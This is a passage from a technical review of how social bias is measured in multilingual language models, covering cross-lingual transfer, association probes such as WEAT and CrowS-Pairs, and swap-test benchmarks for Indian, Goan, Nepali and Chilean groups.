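The companion study compared the same local classifiers with simpler ones without pretraining. Both kinds were trained on the same 200,000 reviews. The pretrained classifiers had less bias overall in every language. In German, the simple classifier often changed its rating from very positive to very negative when a sentence mentioned a minority, while the pretrained one more often moved from neutral to negative.

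These findings are compatible with the results on transfer because one set compares pretraining in the local language with no pretraining, while the other compares it with pretraining in many languages. On this evidence, a team with local labels would do best with a base model pretrained in its own language.

The benefit may not come from pretraining alone. The simple classifier counts words without regard to their order, and its F1 score in Japanese was 0.38, compared with 0.62 for the pretrained one. A classifier that captures so little of a sentence's meaning is more likely to rely on a single word such as "Korean".

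Other studies cast doubt on multilingual pretraining as a general cause of bias. In *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages*, Levy, John and colleagues (2023) pretrained BERT models on Wikipedia in Italian, Chinese, English, Hebrew and Spanish. They trained some models on one language and others on all five, including a version that used no more text in total than a single-language model. Multilingual pretraining had no consistent effect on bias in sentiment ratings.

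Fine-tuning on labels from all five languages at once increased bias in every language and category except race in English and Italian. But the labels came from different kinds of text. When the researchers used only Amazon reviews, in English, Spanish and Chinese, multilingual fine-tuning changed the ratings less, so mixing kinds of text may explain some of the increase.

*Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?* (2024) compared six models trained from scratch on equal amounts of text and found less stereotyping with multilingual training in all five European languages tested. Its tests measured stereotypes rather than sentiment ratings, but the results make it hard to blame multilingual text itself for the increase in the transfer study. That increase may be due to mBERT in particular or to how the researchers fine-tuned it.

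### Whether stereotypes cross languages

A transferred classifier could be biased because it has learned another culture's prejudices or because it misinterprets the local language. Fixing the prejudices might require a different base model, whereas a few locally labelled examples might be enough to correct the misinterpretation.

Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Large Language Models Leak Human Stereotypes across Language Boundaries*, looked for the first cause. They surveyed people in the United States, Russia, China and India about how their societies see 30 groups, and kept the answers of 151 people who passed quality checks. For each language $t$, they then fitted

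$$M_t = \sum_{\ell}\alpha_\ell H_\ell + \beta B_t + C,$$

where $M_t$ is the multilingual model's associations between groups and traits, $H_\ell$ the survey answers in language $\ell$, $B_t$ the associations of a single-language BERT, and $C$ a constant. If $\alpha_{\text{English}}$ is positive for Hindi, the model's Hindi associations resemble American stereotypes more than the Indian survey and the Hindi BERT would predict.

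Of the twelve possible flows of stereotypes from one language to another, three were significant in mBERT, two in the multilingual model mT5 and seven in GPT-3.5. One or two of the 36 tests across the three models might be significant by chance. The effects were small. The largest coefficient in mBERT was 0.06, for Indian stereotypes in Chinese. English stereotypes also appeared in Hindi in mBERT, but the coefficient was only 0.02 and barely significant. In GPT-3.5, English stereotypes appeared in all three other languages.

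Hindi received the most foreign stereotypes, four of the twelve flows. GPT-3.5, for example, associated immigrants more with "threatening" in Hindi and Chinese, which matches the American and Russian surveys. But the single-language Hindi BERT predicted mBERT's associations poorly (a coefficient of 0.08, against 0.33 for English), so it may be a weak control. Cao and colleagues say they can't establish the cause, because they can't remove one language from the training data and compare.

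Some evidence suggests that multilingual models share associations across languages. *Bias Beyond English* (2025), a later study with the same main title as the companion study, found that using English text to reduce a multilingual model's bias could also reduce it in other languages, in tests that included Thai and Indonesian.

But a model doesn't show the same stereotypes in every language. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested ten open models in eight languages, including Hindi and Swahili. Test items' stereotype scores in English correlated only weakly (0.23) with their scores in translation. *AmchiBias* (2026) tested models for Goan caste stereotypes, using a score on which 50% means no preference for the stereotype. Five models scored 54% to 67% in English, but in Konkani, the local language, three of them scored 52%, 44% and 45%. One possible reason is that Konkani has its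 own caste terms, such as *Bamon* for Brahmin, which the models may rarely have seen.

Levy and colleagues also found that their classifiers rated each language's majority religion more positively than other religions, and favoured the nationalities of countries where the language is official. A model that applied American attitudes everywhere would not show these local patterns, although the classifiers also favoured Americans and Canadians in every language.

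A model can make large errors in another language by misinterpreting a phrase, without any foreign prejudice. *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection* (Nozza, 2021) examines tweets containing a common Italian swear phrase that literally insults a woman but is used to express frustration, for example at a broken washing machine. Of 294 Italian tweets with such phrases, mBERT classified 291 correctly after fine-tuning on Italian, but only nine after transfer from other languages. English has no equivalent phrase, so the transferred classifier relied on the words' literal meaning and flagged the tweets as hatred of women.

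These figures exaggerate the effect on ordinary posts because the dataset's creators used keywords to find tweets. The Italian classifier may also have learned to treat any tweet containing the phrase as harmless, in which case it would miss hateful tweets that include it. Still, adding 1% of the Italian training data, about 25 tweets, to English and Spanish examples raised the macro F1 score from 0.44 to 0.66.

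Both causes probably contributed to the results of the sentiment study. Text in German and other Western languages contains similar prejudices against groups such as Arabs, which could explain why mBERT made the German classifier so much worse. English text contains little about Okinawans, and the Japanese race result barely changed. The Chinese gender errors were large, but the average gap was no larger, so they look more like misreading.

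A chat model's safety training can also work differently in another language. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.2 on 4,900 matched prompts in English and Swahili. The model refused 169 in English and none in Swahili. Refusing more isn't always better, but a team can't assume that safeguards it tested in English will work in Swahili.

### Indian, African and Southeast Asian languages

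The transfer study covered no Indian, African or Southeast Asian language. Spanish is widely spoken in Latin America, but the translator who worked on the test sentences came from Spain. Researchers don't seem to have repeated the three-way comparison in Hindi, Hausa or Indonesian, and newer work on such languages mostly measures accuracy.

Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, fine-tuned Llama 3 to detect hate speech in 14 languages and tested each version on the other 13. The classifier trained on Urdu had macro F1 scores of 85 in Hindi and 79 in Bengali, the same as the classifiers trained on those languages.

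| Language of use | Its own labels | All 14 languages | Related group only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 85 | 73 | 90 |
| Bengali | 79 | 66 | 83 |
| Urdu | 85 | 88 | 90 |
| Indonesian | 82 | 84 | 85 |
| Malay | 78 | 62 | 80 |
| English | 96 | 98 | 97 |

Adding labels from every language helped English and hurt Hindi, Bengali and Malay. Bokaei and colleagues chose the related groups after seeing which languages transferred well, so the results in the last column may be optimistic. Similarity between languages explained part of the pattern (a rank correlation of 0.46). Explicit abuse transferred well, while sarcasm and historical references did not. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that slang was the hardest part of its tests in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese.

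English is also a poor source of training data for some African languages. In the name recognition tests in *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025), training on labelled Hausa gave F1 scores over 16% higher on average than training on labelled English. Training on only 2,000 labelled sentences in Nigerian Pidgin worked about as well as training on 14,000 in English.

A few labeled examples in the language of use can also help, though not reliably. *AfriHate* (2025) reports results for a small classifier on hate speech in 15 African languages. The average score rose from 37 with no such examples to 53 with 20. Hausa rose from 24 to 55 and Swahili from 44 to 75, but Tigrinya fell from 49 to 40.

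Training a model on a related language instead of English may introduce that language's prejudices. Levy and colleagues found that classifiers favour each language's majority religion, so a Hindi classifier trained on Urdu posts could be more accurate than one trained on English and still treat Hindus and Muslims differently, which wouldn't show up in the accuracy scores.

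## Testing the base model for stereotypes

An association probe tests which groups a base model links with which qualities. It needs only the model and some words or sentences, not a finished system, so it is easy to run and researchers use it often. Of the 106 papers Gamboa and colleagues reviewed, about a third compared word probabilities and 30% compared a model's internal vectors. Only eight measured errors on a classification task.

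### Comparing lists of words

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) adapts a psychology experiment in which people pair flowers with pleasant words faster than they pair insects with pleasant words. WEAT replaces response times with distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a model. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings.

The researcher chooses two lists of target words, $X$ and $Y$ (such as Norwegian and Nigerian names), and two lists of attributes, $A$ and $B$ (such as pleasant and unpleasant words). For each target word $w$, the test compares its average similarity to the two attribute lists:

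$$s(w) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\cos(w,b).$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The effect size is the difference between the averages for the two target lists, divided by the standard deviation over all the target words:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x) - \text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y)}{\text{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w)}.$$

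Suppose the Norwegian names have an average similarity of 0.30 to the pleasant words and 0.20 to the unpleasant ones, so their average $s$ is 0.10. The Nigerian names average 0.22 and 0.24, so their average $s$ is −0.02. If the standard deviation is 0.10, then $d = 0.12/0.10 = 1.2$. When the lists are of equal length, $d$ always lies between −2 and 2. To check that the result isn't due to chance, researchers shuffle the names between the two lists many times and count how often the shuffled lists give a larger difference.

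WEAT was designed for older models that give each word one fixed embedding. BERT computes a new embedding for each sentence a word appears in, so researchers also have to choose a sentence to put the word in. They usually choose a bland one, such as "This is the ___", and assume it adds no meaning. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, using words for men, women and occupations. When they used BERT's summary of the whole sentence, the scores from "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" were slightly negatively correlated. The results were more stable when they used only the word's own embedding.

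### Filling a gap in a sentence

BERT-type models learn by predicting masked words, so a researcher can also ask for the probability of each country in "A person from ___ is a thief". The raw probabilities are misleading because some countries come up more often than others in any sentence. The usual correction masks the attribute too and divides by the probability of the country in "A person from ___ is a ___":

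$$P'_n = \frac{P(n \mid \text{sentence with the attribute})}{P(n \mid \text{sentence with the attribute masked})}.$$

The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Country | Probability with "thief" | Probability with "thief" masked | Ratio $P'$ | $\log P'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.020 | 0.020 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| Nigeria | 0.012 | 0.003 | 4.0 | 1.39 |
| Norway | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.5 | −0.69 |

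India is the most probable answer only because it is common in sentences of this kind. The word "thief" doesn't change India's probability, but it makes Nigeria four times as probable and Norway half as probable. The probe counts these changes as a stereotype.

With two groups, the researcher can subtract one log ratio from the other. Ahn and Oh (2021), in *Mitigating Language-Dependent Ethnic Bias in BERT*, wanted a single number for many groups, so they took the variance. Their Categorical Bias score averages it over a set of sentence templates $T$ and a set of attributes $A$:

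$$\text{CB} = \frac{1}{|T|\,|A|}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{a\in A}\operatorname{Var}_{n}\big(\log P'_n\big).$$

In the invented example, the three log ratios have a mean of 0.23 and a variance of about 0.75. The score would be zero if "thief" changed every country's probability by the same factor. It doesn't show which country the model associates with theft, so an engineer also has to look at the ratios. (This is a different measure from the Cultural Bias Score used for Arabic.)

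### Comparing whole sentences

Some stereotypes don't fit into a one-word gap. For these, researchers write pairs of sentences that differ only in the group, such as "The Indian driver was careless" and "The Swiss driver was careless", and compare how probable the model finds each one. A BERT-type model can't give the probability of a whole sentence directly. Researchers instead mask one token at a time and multiply the results:

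$$PL(S) = \prod_{t} P(w_t \mid \text{all the other tokens in } S).$$

This pseudo-likelihood includes the group's own name, so a rare name can lower it even where there is no stereotype. CrowS-Pairs, a widely used set of such sentences, avoids this by adding up the log probabilities of only the words that the two sentences share. If the total is −9.0 for the Indian driver and −9.4 for the Swiss one, the pair counts as a preference for the stereotype. The score is the share of pairs with that preference, and 50% means no preference either way.

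A model that has learned nothing about a language would also score about 50%. StereoSet, a similar benchmark, therefore checks whether the model gives meaningful sentences a higher probability than meaningless ones. Without such a check, a score near 50% in a language with little training text could mean that the model hasn't learned the language. This might explain the low scores for Goan caste stereotypes in Konkani.

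### Results in eight languages

Ahn and Oh tested separate BERT models for English, German, Spanish, Korean, Turkish and Chinese, using 30 nationalities, 70 attributes (mostly occupations and legal statuses) and up to ten templates. Professional translators revised machine translations to produce the native-language versions.

The models' associations differed in ways that often match local history. In "A person from ___ is an enemy", the Korean model gave Japan, which once ruled Korea, a normalised probability of 0.31, more than twice that of any other country. The Turkish model gave China a high probability, and the Chinese model did the same for Turkey. Iraq ranked near the top in English, German and Spanish. But some associations were shared, such as Somalia ranking first for "pirates" in English, German and Korean.

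The researchers used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69, to measure how far the distributions differ. The divergence was 0.16 between English and German, 0.38 between English and Korean, and 0.53 between English and Chinese. An engineer who finds no strong prejudice in an English model therefore can't assume the same of a Korean one.

They also compared the single-language models with mBERT.

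| Language | Categorical Bias score, single-language BERT | Categorical Bias score, mBERT |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| German | 5.8 | 0.9 |
| Spanish | 12.4 | 1.0 |
| Turkish | 8.3 | 10.6 |
| Korean | 15.3 | 392.9 |
| Chinese | 65.4 | 208.3 |

Ahn and Oh recommend multilingual models for reducing bias in languages with plenty of text, and attribute the poor results in Korean and Turkish to a shortage of text. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain the Chinese results. A variance of 393 means that the log ratios typically differ from their mean by about 20, or a factor of about 400 million in the ratios themselves. No plausible prejudice is that strong, which suggests a problem with the measurement.

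Tokenization is a likely cause. As in the tests of Asian entities, the method multiplies the probabilities of a name's tokens, so an error in predicting any token adds to the variance. BERT's tokenizers split Chinese into single characters, and Chinese also has the highest score among the single-language models. The scores may therefore help compare two versions of one model, but they are a poor guide to whether Korean text is more prejudiced than German text.

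When the researchers froze mBERT and retrained only the layer that turns its representations into word probabilities, the Chinese score fell from 208 to 22. Most of the measured bias was therefore in that layer, which an engineer building a classifier would replace with a classification layer.

*An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages* (BehnamGhader and Milios, 2022) compares models for English, Greek and Persian. It adapts the Categorical Bias score to use pseudo-likelihoods.

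| Type of bias | English | Greek | Persian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Religion | 4.2 | 17.1 | 20.3 |
| Ethnicity | 4.3 | 6.4 | 10.4 |

One proposed explanation for the Greek and Persian models' higher scores is that their training text included forums and social media, whereas the English BERT learned only from books and Wikipedia. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the Persian model has the lowest gender score. Grammar might explain part of the pattern. In Greek, changing "man" to "woman" also changes the endings of other words in the sentence, and every changed word can add to the difference in probability. The adapted score also doesn't correct for how common each group's name is, so some of the variation would exist without any stereotype.

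The examples are more informative than the totals. For the sentence "___ are always so racist", the most probable group was atheists in English, Muslims in Greek and Jews in Persian. The Persian model linked negative adjectives with "Americans" but not with "people from the United States". The researchers think this is because Iranian media use "Americans" to mean the US government. "People from Israel", however, drew more negative adjectives than "Israelis". A team that tested only one wording could have missed either association.

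These probes also don't show whether a model links a group with violence because its members commit it or because they suffer it. The English and Greek models linked Ukrainians with violence, probably because of news reports about fighting in Ukraine. In English, the most probable "enemy" was the United States, which is hard to read as prejudice against Americans because the training text is mostly American. The models also handled negation badly, sometimes contradicting themselves when a sentence included "not".

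### Why translated word lists mislead

WEAT's original lists come from the United States. Students in Ohio rated the pleasantness of words, and students in Maryland and Illinois had 30 seconds to write down as many flowers, insects, weapons or musical instruments as they could. The psychologists who built the original test then chose items that were familiar and had only one meaning. *The (Undesired) Attenuation of Human Biases by Multilinguality* (España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño, 2022) shows that translation can undo both precautions. The Spanish list had "hoja" for "blade", which also means a sheet of paper. "Fiddle" and "violin" both became "violín", which shortened the list.

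Names cause more serious errors. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) note in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* that the Spanish version of a bias test kept names such as Amy, which are rare in Spanish and sound upper-class. A test meant to measure another kind of bias would therefore partly measure social class. Almost all the Spanish nouns for science and for art were also grammatically feminine. Embeddings of nouns with the same grammatical gender tend to be close together, so the researchers had to add adjectives with both masculine and feminine forms before they could measure gender bias.

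España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño asked native speakers to write new lists, with 25 words in each category, instead of translating the American ones. They used 82 sets of lists in nine languages, including Arabic and Turkish. They chose to compare flowers with insects, and musical instruments with weapons, because people everywhere should have roughly the same preferences, so the expected result is known in advance.

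Results varied widely between speakers of the same language. In one English model, the lists written by three of five native speakers gave effects statistically compatible with zero, although all five described the same preference for flowers over insects. A single list evidently can't represent a language, even when a local person writes it.

The multilingual models mBERT and XLM-R did badly on this test. Their effects were close to zero and sometimes negative, meaning that they associated pleasant words more with insects than with flowers. The test used single words outside any sentence, which may have put these models at a disadvantage. But if a probe can't detect a preference for flowers over insects, a result of zero for caste or tribe is very weak evidence that a model is unbiased.

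*Global Voices, Local Biases* (Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues, 2023) extended the tests to 24 languages, including Bengali, Hindi, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Native speakers corrected machine translations and added five local words to each category. The human versions more often gave larger effects than the machine translations, and the researchers take this as a reason to prefer them. But a larger effect isn't necessarily more accurate. In German, the machine-translated lists showed a significant gender bias that disappeared once the researchers added local words and both gendered forms, so a team using the translated lists would have reported a bias that might not exist.

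A surprising result may reflect a fault in the probe rather than a cultural difference. A Thai model linked insects with pleasant words, while a multilingual model linked flowers with them. Mukherjee and colleagues favoured the Thai model's result because some insects are a delicacy in Thailand. Their Thai annotator said that eating insects was common, but did not say that people associated this with liking them. Multilingual models also linked insects with pleasant words in other languages, where cuisine is a less obvious explanation, so the Thai result could also come from a fault in the probe.

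Mukherjee and colleagues also tested categories that matter in India. The Hindi lists showed significant links between religion and negative adjectives, with an effect size of 0.97 for religious terms and 1.41 for surnames. In Bengali the effect size for religious terms was −1.18, the reverse of the expected prejudice, and the caste tests gave −1.22 in Punjabi and −1.11 in Urdu. Most of the other India-specific tests found no significant effect. These results might reflect real differences between the languages' texts or unsuitable word lists. Mukherjee and colleagues call WEAT an inconsistent measure.

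### Faulty sentence pairs

Sentence pairs look more natural than word lists, but they are easy to write badly. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and two pronoun benchmarks, WinoBias and Winogender. It found that it is often unclear what the benchmarks measure, and that their ambiguities and unstated assumptions threaten the validity of their scores.

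Suppose a benchmark compares "Somali pirates attacked the ship" with "Swiss pirates attacked the ship", and a model assigns a higher probability to the Somali sentence. This might reflect prejudice against Somalis, or it might reflect the facts that Switzerland has no coast and that newspapers have reported on Somali piracy. The benchmark counts both as stereotyping and cannot separate them unless its designers first decide whether factual associations count as harm.

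Translation adds more faults. "He was timid" and "She was timid" both become "Hän oli arka" in Finnish, which leaves nothing to compare. In French, too many words can change, according to Gamboa and colleagues. "Women talk a lot" and "Men talk a lot" can become "Les femmes sont bavardes" and "Les hommes sont bavards", in which half of the words differ. French CrowS-Pairs rewrites such sentences so that only the group changes. It also drops stereotypes that have no French equivalent, such as one that links gay people with the colour pink.

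Few developers document this kind of work. For about half of the 124 benchmarks in the survey, developers involved local people but didn't record which cultural problems they had dealt with. For another 11%, they paid no attention to culture. An engineer who downloads one of these benchmarks often can't tell whether its sentences make sense to the people they describe.

### Whether a probe score predicts decisions

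Even a well-designed probe is useful for approving a system only if its score is related to bias in the system's decisions. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this with two older kinds of word embedding, word2vec and fastText. They made many versions of each, some less biased than normal and some more, by removing stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart after training. They then trained a system on each version and checked whether the WEAT score and the system's bias rose and fell together.

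The researchers found no relationship that held across tasks and languages. For working out which person a pronoun refers to, word2vec showed a moderate positive correlation and fastText showed none. English hate speech detection showed no overall pattern. For the share of hateful tweets the system caught, the correlation was positive when they had moved the words and negative when they had changed the training text. Spanish showed no overall positive correlation for either gender or migrants, even though the researchers had written new Spanish lists, so bad translation can't be the whole explanation.

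Katô and Miyao (2024) argued in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* that the comparison had been unfair. One WEAT test measures whether a model links boys with mathematics and girls with the arts, while the pronoun test concerns doctors and secretaries. They repeated the English experiments on 45 versions of the embeddings, using word lists taken from each task's data. The table shows the range of rank correlations between WEAT and the systems' bias.

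| Task | Standard word lists | Lists taken from the task |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns and occupations | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

Matching the words made the probe much better at predicting bias in the pronoun task. That task consists almost entirely of linking an occupation with "he" or "she", which is exactly the link the probe measures. This agrees with the Apple study's high correlation for gender, which also came from comparing nearly the same judgement twice. Matching the words did little to help the probe predict bias in content moderation, where the system has to consider the whole message because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hateful.

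Both experiments used embeddings that stay fixed while the system learns its task. This should make the system's bias easier to predict than with BERT, where fine-tuning changes the weights. Delobelle and colleagues compared five BERT-type models on assigning occupations to biographies. One variant of WEAT correlated strongly with the bias of the finished classifiers, while CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly. With only five models, such correlations can easily arise by chance.

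### Chilean surnames

These experiments mostly concern gender and race. The most direct test of a category specific to one non-Western or Latin American society uses surnames in Chile, where some surnames are concentrated among wealthy families in a few districts of Santiago. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight chat models with 1,032 prompts each. These models have had instruction training and were probed with a written question, so the study doesn't measure a base model's word probabilities. Like the earlier experiments, however, it tests whether a model's associations predict its decisions.

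The probe used ten elite surnames, ten common ones and ten rare ones. The rare surnames were a control, since elite names also tend to be unusual. For each surname, the model divided 100 points among levels of university prestige and another 100 among types of secondary school. The association gap is the number of points the model gave the highest-status answers for elite names, minus the number it gave them for common names.

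To test decisions, the study used 192 invented profiles of applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each model scored each profile twice, once with an elite surname and once with a common one. The table gives the average difference between the two scores, measured in standard deviations. A positive number means elite names scored higher.

| Model | Association gap (points) | Decision gap (standard deviations) | Shown to be within ±0.10 |
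|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | +0.002 | yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 | yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 | no |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | +0.031 | yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 | yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | +0.095 | no |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 | no |

The association gap was statistically significant in every model except GPT-5.4 Nano. All eight models also gave elite names more high-status points than rare names, so rarity alone doesn't explain the gap.

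A nonsignificant result doesn't show that a decision gap is small, because a noisy experiment can also produce one. The study therefore used an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out a gap larger than 0.10 standard deviations in either direction, a margin set in advance. Five models passed. The results for the two GPT models were too imprecise to tell. Llama's estimated gap was just inside the margin, but the true gap could well be larger.

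An advantage as large as the margin, 0.10 standard deviations, isn't trivial. If scores follow a bell curve and 10% of applicants with common names pass, it would raise the pass rate for those with elite names to 11.9%. The largest gap among the five models that passed the test, Qwen's 0.031, would raise it only to about 10.6%.

The probe ranking was little help in choosing a model. A team that relied on it would have rejected Gemini, whose decisions showed no measurable preference for elite names, and might have chosen Llama, the only model with a statistically significant preference for them. The Llama result is weak evidence against that model, however, since one of eight tests can easily reach significance by chance.

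The correlation between the association gap and the decision gap was 0.20 across the eight models. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the study doesn't establish that the two gaps are unrelated. The association gap also had little to predict, because most of the decision gaps were close to zero and the differences between them may be mostly noise. The stronger finding is that a model can show a clear stereotype about a surname without it affecting a decision.

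The result may depend on how much evidence the model has. Each profile contained four relevant pieces of information, and most of the prompts told the model how to weigh them. When the prompts left out the weights, no preference for elite names remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Nobody tested applications with little information, in which a surname might be the most informative detail. Abdullah X had planned to repeat the runs and try an English version, but dropped these checks because the project had spent $7.10, and its rules allowed them only if spending stayed below $6.75.

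The models also differed in whether they would state the stereotype. When Abdullah X allowed them to answer that a surname isn't enough information, Gemini still inferred status for every elite name, while GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen declined every time, though both had given elite names far more points when forced to choose. A probe that lets a chat model decline may therefore measure its willingness to state a stereotype rather than its associations.

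### What a probe is good for

A high score is a reason to test the finished system on particular groups and words. Ahn and Oh ran a BERT classifier on comments from a public toxicity dataset and found that it wrongly flagged 12.9% of harmless comments mentioning Afghanistan and 10.3% of those mentioning Iraq, compared with 3.0% for France and 1.7% for Italy. A probe that ranked Iraq among the most likely "enemies" would have given an engineer reason to test comments about Iraq, one of the affected countries. But it wouldn't have shown what caused the errors, because comments that mentioned Afghanistan or Iraq were also labelled toxic more often in the training data.

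Probes can also help developers compare versions of one base model, provided that the words, sentences and tokenizer stay the same. Teams working in a language that lacks these tests, such as Hausa, would have to write their own, which takes care. In España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño's pilot study, five of the 14 volunteers failed to finish their lists. Several people should write lists independently, and the team should include a pair with a known answer, such as well-liked and disliked local animals. If the probe fails on that pair, the team can't put much trust in its other results.

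A low score is much weaker evidence. Katô and Miyao found that even when the matched WEAT score was zero, the pronoun system's F1 score was still about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences than on the others, and this was the task on which the probe worked best. Fine-tuning on labelled examples can also add a bias that the base model didn't have. Delobelle and colleagues advise engineers to combine probes that don't rely on embeddings with tests of the finished system, which makes the decisions.

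Association probes also need a word that names a group, so they can't detect when a system misclassifies a message such as "NEPA has taken light".

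## Testing the finished system by changing only the person described

A swap test runs the finished system on two inputs that differ only in the person they describe. Suppose a hiring screen gives an application 71 points with one surname and 64 with another, and gives the same scores on every run. The surname caused the seven-point difference, regardless of what the base model associates with either one. The test needs no labelled data and works on any system that accepts text, including a chat model that returns only an answer. But it reveals only the differences an engineer thinks to test, so testing starts with a list of groups to compare.

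### Groups that American lists leave out

*Bias in the Tails* (2026), an audit of CV screening, uses 320 American first names, divided into White, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women. These categories may suit an employer in Ohio, but almost every applicant in Mumbai would count as Asian, so a hiring screen that marked down Dalits and favoured Brahmins could pass the test. In Lagos, the same categories would put Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo applicants in one group.

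Researchers have built local lists in several ways. Bhatt and colleagues argued in 2022 that fairness research had to be rethought for India. SeeGULL, which covers stereotypes from 178 countries, combines a language model's suggestions with human checks. The SPICE collection came from asking the public. *FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan and colleagues, 2025) covers Indian society in more detail, with a benchmark of 85 groups. Comparing every group with every other in its category takes 948 pairings.

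| Category | Groups | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Regional identities | 30 | 435 |
| Castes | 24 | 276 |
| Tribes | 19 | 171 |
| Religions and sects | 12 | 66 |

About twenty annotators from different regions, languages and communities wrote down stereotypes they knew from their own lives. Five sociologists then removed neutral statements, such as "Sikhs wear turbans", leaving around 20 stereotypes per group. They also helped list situations where prejudice might matter, from pickpocketing to scholarships. The team wrote 50 sample scenarios for each task, had GPT-4o produce more, and checked them by hand. The finished benchmark has about 20,000 scenario templates.

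### The three tasks in *FairI Tales*

In the plausibility task, a model reads two versions of a scenario, such as a Hindu man picking a tourist's pocket and a Muslim man doing the same, and chooses the more plausible one. In the judgment task, it reads about two people and decides which one caused a problem or deserves a prize, although the text favours neither. In the generation task, it answers the same request for help on behalf of different groups, for example advice for a Telugu employee who keeps arriving late. Another model, Llama 3.3, then judges which answer is better. Llama 3.3 agreed with human judges over 90% of the time.

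Nawale and colleagues treated each choice as a match between two groups and ranked the groups by their results, much as chess federations rank players. They then compared each group's rank in bad situations with its rank in good ones:

$$\text{rank shift} = \text{rank}_{\text{bad}} - \text{rank}_{\text{good}}.$$

Rank 1 goes to the group the model chooses most readily. If a caste ranks 2nd for crimes and 20th for awards, its rank shift is 2 − 20 = −18, which indicates a bias against it.

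Averaged over 14 models, the judgment task showed a bias against Dalits and Chamars and in favour of Brahmins and Iyyengars. It also showed a bias against Biharis, Haryanvis and people from the north-east. The pattern was different for religion, where the large religions tended to have negative shifts and Buddhists, Jains and Sufis had positive ones.

Win rates are more informative than rank shifts, which don't show how large a bias is. If all 24 castes won between 49% and 51% of their matches, the ranks would still run from 1 to 24. In plausibility scenarios about crime, the models chose Dalits in nearly 70% of matches and Brahmins in less than 35%.

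To measure stereotyping, the researchers counted how often a model linked a group with the stereotype about it. The average was over 50%, while a model that chose at random among the two groups and refusing to answer would average 33%. The models linked Dalits with inferior occupations in nearly 72% of cases and Brahmins in about 40%.

How often a model refused to choose depended heavily on the task. The table gives refusal rates for castes in bad situations, counting answers that chose both groups or neither as refusals.

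| Model | Plausibility task | Judgment task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 61% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 | 1% | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 26% |

Gemini refused one in thirteen plausibility questions but five in six judgment questions. Its ranking in the judgment task therefore depends on the one-sixth of questions it answered, which may not be typical. Offering "none of the above" as an answer also raised the refusal rates of the models tested.

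These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often. The tasks also differ from most real decisions, since an employer would not ask a model which of two castes is more likely to produce a pickpocket. The benchmark is most useful to a team in India as a source of groups and situations for its own tests.

### Smaller places and one neighbouring country

A national list can still miss divisions that matter within a single state. *AmchiBias* covers 37 groups in Goa, including landlords, tenants, toddy tappers, people back from jobs in the Gulf, and speakers of different forms of Konkani. One of its creators, a native Goan, chose the groups and checked them with other Goans. GPT-4o-mini then proposed 370 links between a group and a trait. Three Goans from different regions and religious communities voted on each, and 316 got at least two votes.

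Their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers attribute this to real differences of opinion among Goans about which stereotypes exist. Another weakness is that voting can only remove false suggestions, not add stereotypes the chat model never proposed. The Indian team avoided this by collecting stereotypes from residents first.

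Pandey and Chhetri (2026) wrote over 2,400 pairs of English sentences about gender, ethnicity, caste and religion in Nepal, drawing on the census, policy documents and earlier research. Thirteen reviewers, each with a separate batch, accepted the assigned category for 92% of the pairs. This shows that the pairs are well sorted, but it doesn't measure how many Nepalis hold each stereotype.

The Nepali pairs also don't work as a swap test, because they keep the group the same and change the claim. In one pair, one sentence is the stereotype that men of the Tharu people are good at farming but not at studying, and the other describes Tharu men who do well academically. Comparing the two shows whether a model accepts the stereotype. To test whether a hiring screen treats Tharu applicants fairly, an engineer could reuse the groups and topics but would have to write new pairs.

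### Writing pairs that differ in only one way

The best starting point is text like the system's real input, such as old complaints or applications with the personal details removed. Local people should check that each version still sounds natural after the person described is changed.

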